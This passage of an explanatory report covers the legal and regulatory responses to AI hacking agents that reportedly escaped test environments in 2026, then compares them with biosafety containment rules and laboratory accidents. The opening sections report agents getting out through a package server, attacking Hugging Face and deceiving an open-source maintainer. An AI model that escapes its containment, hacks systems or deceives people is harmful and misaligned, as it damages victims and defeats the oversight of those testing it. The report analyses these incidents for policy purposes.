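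Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has much the same effect. A person commits its basic offence by making a computer perform a function "with intent to secure access" to a program or data, knowing at the time that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so a tester who released an agent to break into whatever it found could be guilty, but one who believed the target was simulated would lack the necessary knowledge. The separate offence of recklessly impairing a computer also requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised. AISI's staff only allowed internet access, which is lawful, and the agents chose to deceive the maintainers.

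### Negligence and nuisance

A negligence claim needs no proof of intent. The victim has to show that the tester owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable tester would have, and so caused a loss for which the law allows damages. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared this to keeping a tiger and leaving the cage unlocked, which makes the keeper responsible for what the tiger does even if he meant no harm. The law on tigers is often stricter than negligence and makes the keeper pay even if the cage was well secured, whereas a negligence claim against a tester would depend on whether it took reasonable care to contain the AI.

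On that question, the victims can cite the warnings OpenAI missed and Anthropic's unchecked assumption about its contractor. Testers could reply that they followed common practice, but a court may decide that a whole industry has been careless. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking weather radios, even though few tugs carried them at the time.

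Showing a loss that courts will compensate is harder. Hugging Face's known losses were mainly clean-up costs, and courts in both the US and England often refuse negligence damages for purely financial harm. The open-source maintainer whom AISI's agent deceived might have no loss to claim for. Without an agreed standard, each court would also have to decide after the event what reasonable containment was. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment, the containment measures they relied on and the staff who approved the decision. This is sensible legal advice, but good records can help a company defend itself in court without making anyone's servers more secure.

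Public nuisance law, the approach California has chosen, avoids some of these problems because the government can sue on behalf of the public and ask a court to stop the conduct.

### Investigations and enforcement so far

By early December no court or regulator had found that an escape from a test broke the law. The most advanced case is in California, where Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November after an investigation and a subpoena. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its tests, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies.

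The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called Hugging Face one of 80 known incidents, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Until OpenAI or the court reveals what happened in each case, the number is a poor measure of harm. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

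California wants penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counts very many. The injunction it seeks matters more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* says the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge could therefore write the first binding containment rules for AI tests, though they would apply to only one company.

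Other states acted earlier. In a letter of 4 August, a 15-member coalition led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. One member, Alabama, followed with a subpoena later that month. Some officials do not clearly distinguish between testing a model and releasing it. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" the experimental model, which it had only been testing.

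The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is conducting an industry-wide inquiry. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls this inquiry the first official US enforcement action to deal with rogue agents. The FBI had not announced an investigation by late September, and its director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would pursue people who build models to commit crimes. That description would exclude every tester in the 2026 incidents. Senator Josh Hawley has opened a congressional investigation.

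The AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and on 6 November it asked how many incidents had occurred and which took place in Europe. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Proceedings could settle whether the testing exemption protects a developer whose agent escapes its test environment.

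### What the rules leave uncovered

| Rule | Applies before release? | Prescribes containment? | Binds third-party evaluators? | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed | No; the Code mentions sandboxes to protect model weights and prevent sabotage | No, only the provider | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code |
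| California SB 53 | Yes, for risks from internal use | No; developers write their own frameworks | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; narrow definition |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, in part | No; developers write their own frameworks | No | 72 hours |
| US voluntary hacking tests | Yes, if the developer takes part | No public requirement | No public requirement | No public requirement |
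| White House Accord | Yes, through general "internal controls" | No | No, only the six signatories | No legal duty |
| UK testing by AISI | Yes, by agreement | No legal requirement | AISI sets its own controls | No AI-specific legal duty |
| Computer misuse law | Yes | No | Yes, if intent and knowledge are present | None |
| Negligence | Yes | No, only reasonable care | Yes | None |

The rules that apply to every tester don't require containment, and the AI laws that could require it apply mainly to developers. A contractor can therefore run a hacking agent with its safeguards off, behind barriers that no outsider has checked, and face legal trouble only if the agent gets out and someone can prove fault. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases.

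Regulators also don't learn about most near misses. When OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through the package server in May, nobody had died, no critical infrastructure had failed and no known victim had complained. On a natural reading of the reporting rules, OpenAI had no incident to report. In July, agents got out through the same server.

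## How do biosafety rules contain dangerous work?

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have worked under written containment rules since the 1970s. The rules grade work by risk and set precautions for each grade. For riskier work, someone other than the researcher has to approve the precautions before the work begins. In the United States, most of the technical detail comes from a manual that has no legal force of its own, but funding conditions and a law on the most dangerous microbes require labs to contain their work. The UK and the EU regulate work with genetically modified organisms directly through legislation.

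### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. One fear was that a harmless laboratory bacterium could become a health hazard once it carried genes from a virus. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end.

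According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, scientists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and even less about whether added DNA would help them survive. The conference participants still agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead behind suitable barriers. They wanted researchers to treat containment as an essential part of designing an experiment, and to match its strength to the estimated risk. Because the estimates were so uncertain, they wanted protection to be strictest at first and to change as knowledge improved.

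The statement described four levels of physical containment. Minimal-risk work needed little more than lab coats, prompt disinfection and a ban on eating and smoking. Low-risk work added limits on who could enter, and safety cabinets for steps that throw fine droplets into the air. For moderate-risk work, the laboratory also had to keep its air pressure lower than its surroundings so that air would flow inward. High-risk work required airlocks, showers for people leaving, and treatment of exhaust air and waste.

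Some experiments were too dangerous even for the highest level of containment, so the participants deferred them. These included copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

The participants expected biological containment to improve safety the most. This means weakening the organism so that it cannot survive or spread outside the laboratory. A researcher can choose bacteria that die in natural environments and a vector, the carrier that takes new DNA into a cell, that grows only in those bacteria. In 1976 the microbiologist Roy Curtiss produced a well-known example, a strain of *E. coli* called χ1776. It needed nutrients rarely found outside a laboratory and was sensitive to the bile salts in the human gut.

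The two kinds of containment back each other up. If a filter fails, the weakened organism should die outside, and if the organism proves hardier than expected, the room should still hold it. The Asilomar participants insisted on rigorous tests of weakened organisms before anyone relied on them.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued its first Guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1976. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the Asilomar meeting's approach to physical and biological containment as their model. For biological containment, the Guidelines define two classes of weakened organism. In the stricter class, fewer than one in 100 million organisms may escape under specified test conditions, either by surviving or by passing the DNA to another organism. A laboratory can check that it meets this performance rule before the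 experiment.

### The four biosafety levels

The modern levels come from a manual that NIH publishes with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The current version is *Biosafety in microbiological and biomedical laboratories (BMBL), 6th edition* (2020). Each biosafety level (BSL) combines working practices, safety equipment and building features, and adds to the level below. The main equipment is the biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker and filters it.

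| Level | Typical microbes | Practices | Safety equipment | Building features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Those that rarely make healthy adults ill, such as harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing, no eating or drinking, regular disinfection of surfaces | Lab coats; gloves and eye protection as needed | Doors, a sink and surfaces that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 | Those that cause moderate disease, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, biohazard signs, training in work with pathogens | Safety cabinets for steps likely to cause splashes or airborne droplets | Self-closing doors, an eyewash station, a method of decontaminating waste |
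| BSL-3 | Those that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Tightly controlled access, medical surveillance of staff, decontamination of all waste | Safety cabinets for all open work with infectious material; respirators where the risk requires them | Entry through two sets of self-closing doors, inward airflow, no recirculation of exhaust air |
| BSL-4 | Those that cause often fatal disease with no approved vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Change of clothing on entry, shower on exit, decontamination of everything that leaves | Sealed cabinets with built-in gloves, or full-body suits with their own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone, airlocks, dedicated ventilation with filtered exhaust, treatment of liquid waste |

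At the first two levels, containment depends mostly on good habits and the safety cabinet, and little on the room. From BSL-3 upwards, the building is also a barrier, so a laboratory has to confirm that a BSL-3 facility performs as designed before work begins, and test it again every year. Airflow can reverse when a fan fails or somebody changes the ventilation, and people in the room might not notice.

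The biosafety levels combine rules that require a result with rules that prescribe a specific measure. In his slides on *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, biosafety official Jeff Potts calls the manual's guidelines performance-based. That fits the rule on inward airflow, which a laboratory can choose how to produce, but the rule requiring two sets of self-closing doors is prescriptive. The levels prescribe measures where the right one is well established and require results where buildings differ.

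### Why the organism alone does not fix the level

A biosafety level describes how to carry out a particular piece of work, while a risk group classifies an organism by how badly it harms people, how easily it spreads and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. People often confuse the two, partly because both run from 1 to 4. Risk group 2, for example, covers organisms linked to disease that is "rarely serious" and often treatable (NIH, 2013). An organism missing from the risk group lists has to be assessed and does not count as group 1 by default.

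The containment required for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, depended on whether the work involved growing the virus. In June 2020 the European Commission put the virus in risk group 3 through Directive 2020/739. The directive allowed laboratories to do diagnostic work that did not grow the virus under procedures equivalent to at least containment level 2, the rough European counterpart of BSL-2. Work that grew the virus required level 3, with the laboratory at lower pressure than the air outside. CDC made much the same distinction in its pandemic guidance.

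Growing a virus is riskier than running a typical diagnostic test for it, even though the organism and its risk group are the same. In the test, a technician takes a small sample from a swab and adds a chemical that breaks the virus apart. A machine then copies and detects fragments of its genetic material, which cannot infect anyone. The riskiest part is the short time before the chemical acts, and a safety cabinet can contain the virus until then. To grow the virus, technicians infect living cells and let it multiply, often to far higher concentrations than in the swab. They may handle the culture for days, and a dropped flask would release much more live virus than a dropped sample.

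Genetic modification makes it harder to choose a containment level. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft replacement for the NIH Guidelines. Under the draft, the level for a mixed influenza virus would depend on the risk group of the virus that supplied most of its eight genome segments. If five came from a group 3 virus, the work would have to take place at BSL-3. But a single gene from the strain that caused the 1918 pandemic would require BSL-3 with extra precautions, whatever the rest of the virus contained.

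Because a simple majority rule cannot cover an organism built from many sources, the draft requires researchers to consider the risk group of each source, the function of each sequence and the chance that the parts are more dangerous together than apart. They must first assume that every sequence will work as it did in its original organism. If an organism is new and the manual recommends no level for it, researchers cannot start work until NIH has set one.

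### Why the WHO moved away from fixed levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes its own laboratory biosafety manual for countries with very different resources. The third edition, from 2004, used the same four levels and listed them alongside the four risk groups. It also told laboratories to assess risk, but many users matched the numbers directly and assumed that a group 3 organism always needed a level 3 building.

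The fourth edition, published in December 2020, replaced the four levels with three sets of measures. Core requirements apply to all laboratories and are enough for most work. Laboratories add heightened control measures where an assessment finds more risk, and use maximum containment measures for the small amount of work that could have the most serious consequences. To choose among them, a laboratory gathers information, evaluates the risks, plans how to control them, puts the measures in place and reviews how well they work.

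The WHO had two main reasons. First, risk depends on the procedure and the skill of the person doing it as well as on the organism's hazard, and expensive engineering does little to make up for poor training. Second, high containment is expensive. A laboratory built to a fixed high level for work that doesn't need it may struggle to maintain its ventilation and filters, and a badly maintained BSL-3 laboratory can be worse than a well-run simpler one.

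The WHO's reasoning is persuasive, but its approach relies on laboratory staff to judge risks correctly, which is much harder for an inspector to check than whether a laboratory has two sets of doors. Small laboratories may also have nobody qualified to make the judgement, and a laboratory under pressure to start work has a reason to be lenient. The American manual combines its four levels with a risk assessment of each experiment. NIH has not settled the matter, and in 2026 it consulted on whether risk groups are still a useful starting point compared with biosafety levels, particularly for modified organisms.

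### Funding conditions and biosafety committees

The CDC and NIH biosafety manual is advisory. Laboratories must follow it only when another rule, contract or permit requires them to.

A university that receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research must follow the NIH Guidelines or risk losing the money. The Guidelines require the university to set up an institutional biosafety committee, register it with NIH and report changes in its membership each year. The committee reviews planned experiments and the containment that researchers propose.

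Riskier experiments need more approval. MTSU (2026), Middle Tennessee State University's summary of the Guidelines, gives the example of inserting a gene for a toxin that kills vertebrates at less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. That needs approval from both NIH and the committee. Many experiments with organisms in risk groups 2 to 4 need only the committee's approval, but must have it before the work starts. Under the current Guidelines, a committee needs NIH's agreement to lower the containment level.

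Institutions must report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. They must report an accident immediately if it clearly exposes somebody at BSL-2, or if it might have exposed somebody at BSL-3 or BSL-4. They must also post online the minutes of their committees' meetings held since June 2025.

The main weakness of a funding condition is that it applies only to those who take the money. A private company with no NIH support can ignore the Guidelines unless a local law, a customer or its own policy requires it to follow them. The Guidelines also cover only recombinant and synthetic genetic material, so a dangerous virus that hasn't been genetically modified can fall outside them.

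The draft policy NIH released on 19 August 2026 would close the second gap and narrow the first. It covers wild disease-causing organisms, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease) as well as modified organisms. An institution that receives any NIH funding would have to apply the policy to all its biomedical research on these hazards, including projects funded by others. It would also have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance and wait for approval before starting. The approval would last up to four years.

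The draft is more specific about who checks the work. A committee would need at least five members with suitable expertise, including two with no other connection to the institution, to represent the surrounding community. No member could help approve a project in which they had an interest. An institution with a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory would also need a biological safety officer to inspect it periodically and investigate accidents. The draft relaxes some controls for lower-risk work. One member or a small group could approve routine work for the whole committee, and a committee could lower containment for group 2 organisms without asking NIH.

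Laboratories would have to report incidents to NIH within 24 hours and give a full account within 30 days. This would include possible releases after equipment failures at BSL-3 or BSL-4, "even when redundant systems were functioning properly". For example, a laboratory would have to report the failure of one of two filters even if the other held. The AI laws now in force generally require reports only after serious harm. Institutions would also have to post every incident report on a public website, including those that need not go to NIH, according to a comparison of the draft with the current Guidelines (NIH, 2026).

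Laboratories could also send confidential reports of near misses to a new national data centre. NIH promises not to use these to punish anyone, as long as no organism escaped and nobody was infected at work. Public reports let neighbours and funders judge a laboratory, while confidential reports may persuade staff to admit mistakes that nobody would otherwise hear about. The consultation closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

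### The Select Agent Regulations

In the United States, the Select Agent Regulations cover the most dangerous organisms and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. They apply to anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent, whether at a university, a company or a government laboratory. CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the programme together. The list includes Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. It also includes laboratory-made hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 with genes that helped the original SARS virus cause disease, but not ordinary SARS-CoV-2.

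A laboratory must register before it can hold a listed agent. It names a responsible official, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and other records. The laboratory also writes plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, trains its staff, and tests the plans every year with a drill or exercise. Its registration lasts at most three years, and inspectors can visit without warning. The regulations direct laboratories to consider the CDC and NIH manual when they write a biosafety plan, so inspectors can ask about the manual even though it is advisory.

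A registered laboratory still needs separate federal approval for certain restricted experiments, such as deliberately making a listed agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. It must also notify the programme immediately if an agent is lost or stolen, or gets past the primary barriers of the containment area. It must report a release even if nobody falls ill.

A laboratory that breaches the rules can lose its registration, and with it the right to keep the agent. The government can also impose civil fines, and knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. In the terms used for AI testing, the rules are binding, apply before any release, and cover contractors as well as the organisations that hire them. However, they do not cover an unlisted organism with the same dangerous properties until officials add it to the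 list.

### UK and EU law on modified organisms

In the European Union, Directive 2009/41/EC regulates the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning work in which barriers limit their contact with people and the environment. Before starting, the user assesses the risk and places the work in one of four classes, from negligible risk in class 1 to high risk in class 4. Each class has its own containment measures. A user who is unsure which of two classes applies must apply the stricter measures unless the authorities accept evidence that the weaker ones are enough.

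The class also determines whether the user must notify the authorities of the work or get their consent. For work in any class, the user must notify the authorities before first using the premises. For class 2, the user must also notify them of the work itself, and can start at once if the premises already have clearance for that class or a higher one. Otherwise, the user must wait 45 days and can begin unless the authorities object. Work in classes 3 and 4 cannot begin without written consent. The authorities have 45 days to decide if the premises already have approval for such work, and 90 days if they don't.

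This arrangement lets officials focus on dangerous work, since most modified organisms in research are harmless and approving every experiment in advance would overwhelm any regulator. But it depends on users classifying their projects honestly, because a user who puts a class 3 project in class 2 avoids the need for consent. Inspections and the duty to keep the risk assessment available help catch such errors.

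The UK has kept the same basic system since leaving the EU, through the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, handles notifications and inspects laboratories, and breaching the regulations is a criminal offence. Both the UK regulations and the directive require users to report accidents to the authorities immediately. An accident means a significant, unintended release that could cause immediate or delayed harm to people or the environment, so users must report it even if no harm has occurred yet.

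### Gain-of-function research and the limits of containment

All these rules cover how to do dangerous work safely. US policy on gain-of-function research also addresses whether some of it should take place at all. Such research gives an organism new abilities, and the controversial kind makes a pathogen deadlier, easier to spread or harder to treat.

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for new rules within months. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. Meanwhile, agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu.

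The policy came on 20 July 2026. U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes are:

- making an agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
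- making an agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Research that might produce one of these outcomes can still receive funding after a new independent body confirms that it will not fall under the ban. The researcher's safety plan must show how the project will avoid the banned result, and a safer laboratory does not make a banned experiment eligible. The Asilomar participants, by contrast, deferred their most dangerous experiments because the containment available in 1975 was not good enough, which left open the possibility of allowing them once containment improved.

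The policy replaces earlier ones dating back to 2012 and shifts from lists of pathogens to a risk test that can apply to any biological agent. The researcher, the institution and the funding agency must each attest that a project is not in a banned category, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The review body can audit up to a quarter of these attestations. If a project unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

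A test of risk can catch an organism that nobody thought to list, but it is harder to apply than a list. The policy excludes results that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, and includes those with a "non-trivial likelihood". Two careful committees could disagree about whether an experiment qualifies. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation think the vague wording could complicate the rules. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, said it aimed to chill all research on infectious disease, as Huxiu reports. Her claim about the policy's purpose goes beyond its text, which leaves most research eligible. Still, a researcher who risks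 five years without funding has good reason to avoid borderline work.

Much depends on guidance from the funding agencies. The policy sets two different deadlines for it, 120 days (17 November 2026) and 180 days (16 January 2027). In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH used the earlier date and said that flagged projects would stay paused until the guidance and the review body were in place. The guidance appears not to have come out by early December.

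Like the NIH Guidelines, the policy works through federal money. It requires institutions that receive federal money to look for dangerous gain-of-function research funded from other sources and report it every year, but it only encourages laboratories with no federal funding to follow similar procedures. The law firm Jones Day (2026) pointed out in November that, by the policy's own account, stopping all such research would take a new statute. Until Congress passes one, a privately funded laboratory can legally do some of the experiments that the government considers too dangerous to fund, if they do not involve a listed agent or break another law.

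## How well have biosafety rules worked?

Laboratory infections seem to have become rarer since the mid-twentieth century, and very few people now fall ill from working with the organisms that governments control most tightly. It is hard to say how much the rules contributed, because nobody has tracked comparable laboratories without rules. Accident reports are more useful for showing how containment fails, and some of the best-documented failures happened at leading public institutes.

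### Infections and escapes since 2000

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists cases found in journals, accident databases and online reports. It includes 309 people who caught an infection through laboratory work, eight of whom died. It also includes 16 escapes, in which a pathogen accidentally got past its barriers, though in four of these it stayed inside the laboratory.

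*Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, accounted for 154 of the infections. One US outbreak among students and staff in teaching and clinical laboratories infected 109 people across 38 states. Organisms in risk group 2 caused 81% of all the infections, and those in group 4 caused only three. These figures don't prove that the strictest laboratories are the safest, because far fewer people work in them.

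Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69% of the infections to procedural errors. This category includes poor training, the wrong protective equipment and even sniffing a culture dish. People's conduct seems to have mattered more often than broken equipment, but the category is too broad to show which rule would have helped.

The number of escapes is a poor measure of the harm they cause. Most made nobody ill, but in 2019 *Brucella* bacteria began escaping from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, that had used expired disinfectant. They infected 10,528 people, about 34 times the 309 laboratory infections in the review.

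*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events involving pathogens that could be used as weapons or that need similar safeguards. The list includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Manheim and Lewis did not search systematically, and they call the result an underestimate. The largest event listed is the 1977 reappearance of an influenza strain, which infected millions. Human action almost certainly reintroduced the strain, but the cause could have been a laboratory escape, a vaccine trial or a deliberate release.

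Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, counted 81 deaths and 148 outbreaks of five or more cases among 1,126 incidents. Their regression models, which try to separate the effect of each factor from the others, linked higher-containment facilities to better outcomes. This is some of the most direct evidence that physical containment works. But the models cover only reported incidents, so they cannot show whether high containment prevents incidents. A minor accident is also more likely to be recorded if it happens in a BSL-4 laboratory than in a teaching laboratory, which would make high containment look more protective than it is.

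### Releases under the Select Agent Regulations

According to its annual report, the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces these regulations, oversaw 230 organisations and 8,902 people with approved access in 2024. It carried out 196 inspections and received nine reports of losses, 273 of releases and none of theft. Poor record-keeping explained eight of the losses, and the laboratory found the missing material in the ninth.

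A needlestick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet can count as a release, even if nothing leaves the building. Of the 273 releases, 231 exposed somebody at work, but nobody fell ill.

Only 83 of the release reports came from registered laboratories. The other 190 came from unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories that open a patient's sample and learn later that it contains a listed organism. Unregistered laboratories provided medical checks or treatment to 876 people, compared with 69 at registered ones. This difference could arise even if the rules had no effect, because registered researchers know which organism they are handling and hospital technicians often don't.

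Earlier figures give a rough idea of the trend. US authorities received 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010, 11 of which described infections, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). In 2023 the Federal Select Agent Program received 215 reports, and one worker fell ill. Reports per year have more than doubled, while infections have fallen from about three every two years to one in 2023 and 2024 together. Manheim and Lewis attribute the rise in reports to better reporting, not to more accidents. That is plausible because staff now report many exposures that don't lead to infection, but there have been too few infections to prove that the infection rate has fallen.

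### What the counts leave out

Workers may keep quiet about an accident because they expect blame, and laboratories may do so because they could lose funding. Manheim and Lewis found that a 2019 review of published medical papers included only three of the 71 events they had listed. They also describe an anonymous survey that found between 74 and 95 laboratory infections in Belgium from 2007 to 2012, although only three had been public knowledge.

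Canada shows that a legal duty to report can bring many more laboratory incidents to light. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in those six years. Blacksell and colleagues, who relied on public sources, found three Canadian infections for the whole period from 2000. Mandatory reporting also captures events that harm nobody. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, of which 361 were confirmed exposures.

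To turn accident counts into rates, researchers need to know how many laboratories exist and how many hours people work in them. Merler and colleagues estimate that there are several thousand BSL-3 facilities worldwide, but no official figure exists. Canada again comes closest to providing a rate. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) report 67.5 exposure incidents per 1,000 active licences in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*. That figure doesn't adjust for hours worked, and a busy laboratory will have more accidents than a quiet one with the same precautions.

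Comparisons with the past are also difficult. A US survey published in 1951 covered about 5,000 laboratories and found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Blacksell and colleagues cautiously suggest that infections have become less frequent since then, possibly because of better laboratory practice. But *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* partly credits vaccines, which protect workers even when containment fails. Simple changes of habit also helped. In an early study of laboratory typhoid infections, 16 of the 23 people whose route of infection was identified had sucked liquid into a pipette by mouth. Laboratories now use mechanical pipettes, and they don't need inspections to keep doing so.

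### Beijing, 2004

In spring 2004, less than a year after health authorities contained the SARS epidemic, two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught the disease at work. One, a postgraduate student, fell ill in late March and travelled by train to her home province of Anhui before doctors recognised that she had SARS. Her mother, who nursed her, died of the disease. A nurse who had treated the student in Beijing also caught the virus, and it spread from her to five more people. Blacksell and colleagues report that 747 people were exposed.

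Neither researcher was known to have worked with live SARS virus. A Chinese investigation traced the infections to material that staff had treated to kill the virus and then moved from a high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one. The treatment had not worked, and nobody had properly checked that it had. Staff in the ordinary laboratory took only the precautions needed for dead virus.

Sources disagree about the institute's containment level, possibly because the virus came from a BSL-3 laboratory and infected people in a BSL-2 one. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* places the infections in the BSL-3 laboratory, while Manheim and Lewis place them in the BSL-2 one. Sources also differ on the number of cases. The World Health Organization counted nine in the spring outbreak, and the 11 in Blacksell and colleagues' table probably include two laboratory workers whose February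 infections were discovered later.

The airlocks and filters of a BSL-3 laboratory did nothing to prevent this, because staff carried the virus out, thinking it was safe. They had not tested the material first, which they could have done by adding some of it to living cells and waiting to see whether any virus grew. After the outbreak, the head of China's disease control agency resigned, and in November 2004 the government issued binding national regulations on laboratory biosafety.

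### Pirbright, 2007

On 3 August 2007, tests confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a farm in Surrey, in the south of England. The strain dated from a British outbreak in 1967 and no longer circulated among animals, so suspicion fell at once on the nearby Pirbright site. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research centre, and Merial, a private company, both used the strain there. Merial grew the virus in much larger volumes to make vaccine.

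Merial treated its liquid waste with citric acid, which both organisations knew might leave some virus alive. The waste then ran through shared drains to the institute's final treatment plant. The drains were therefore part of the containment, but they were old, and neither organisation inspected or maintained them properly. Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) concluded that live virus had probably leaked into the soil during a very wet July. Lorries from a building project on the site probably carried contaminated mud past the first farm.

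People on the site had known for several years that the drains needed work, but they could not agree on who should pay. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) licensed each organisation separately and inspected the site. It was also a major customer of the institute, paying it for research and disease testing, so it might have had to pay part of the bill if its inspectors had demanded new drains. The body best placed to insist on repairs therefore had a reason not to, although this doesn't prove that its inspectors were lenient.

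Officials confirmed the disease at eight premises, twice as many as Manheim and Lewis list. Farmers and the government together lost well over £100 million, mostly through slaughter, restrictions on moving animals and a ban on exports.

Several reviews followed. The microbiologist Brian Spratt examined safety at the site and concluded that the drains were the likely source. Bill Callaghan, who had chaired the UK's Health and Safety Commission, examined the regulation and recommended a single framework for human and animal pathogens, with HSE as the regulator. Iain Anderson reviewed the government's response to the outbreak and thought it much better than the response to the far larger epidemic of 2001. In 2008 HSE took over from Defra in inspecting laboratories that hold dangerous animal pathogens.

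Blacksell and colleagues list no later escape of foot-and-mouth virus from Pirbright up to 2021. The change of inspector may have helped, but so may the site's new high-containment building, and one outbreak is too few to establish the earlier rate of escapes. Independent inspection did not prevent every kind of error. In 2012, when HSE was already the inspector, a government veterinary laboratory elsewhere in Surrey sent out live anthrax by mistake.

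### CDC, 2014

The CDC helps write the US biosafety manual and run the Select Agent Program. In June 2014, one of its BSL-3 laboratories in Atlanta prepared anthrax samples for a trial of a machine that identifies bacteria. Staff treated the bacteria with a chemical, checked a sample for growth after 24 hours and saw none. They then sent the material to other CDC laboratories with lower containment, where people handled it without protection against live anthrax.

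About a week later, a scientist who was about to throw away the test plates noticed that bacteria had grown on one of them. CDC first announced that up to 75 staff might have been exposed, and many took antibiotics. Nobody fell ill, and CDC later judged that infection had been very unlikely, partly because the sample that grew had been treated for much less time than the material that left the room.

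CDC's report found that the laboratory had no approved written plan for the work and had used a method nobody had shown to be reliable for anthrax. It had also used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have done. During the investigation, CDC's leaders learned that months earlier one of the agency's influenza laboratories had accidentally contaminated a sample with the deadly H5N1 bird flu virus and shipped it to an outside laboratory. CDC temporarily closed both laboratories and halted transfers from all its high-containment laboratories. Agriculture Department officials carried out the outside inspection so that CDC would not be inspecting itself.

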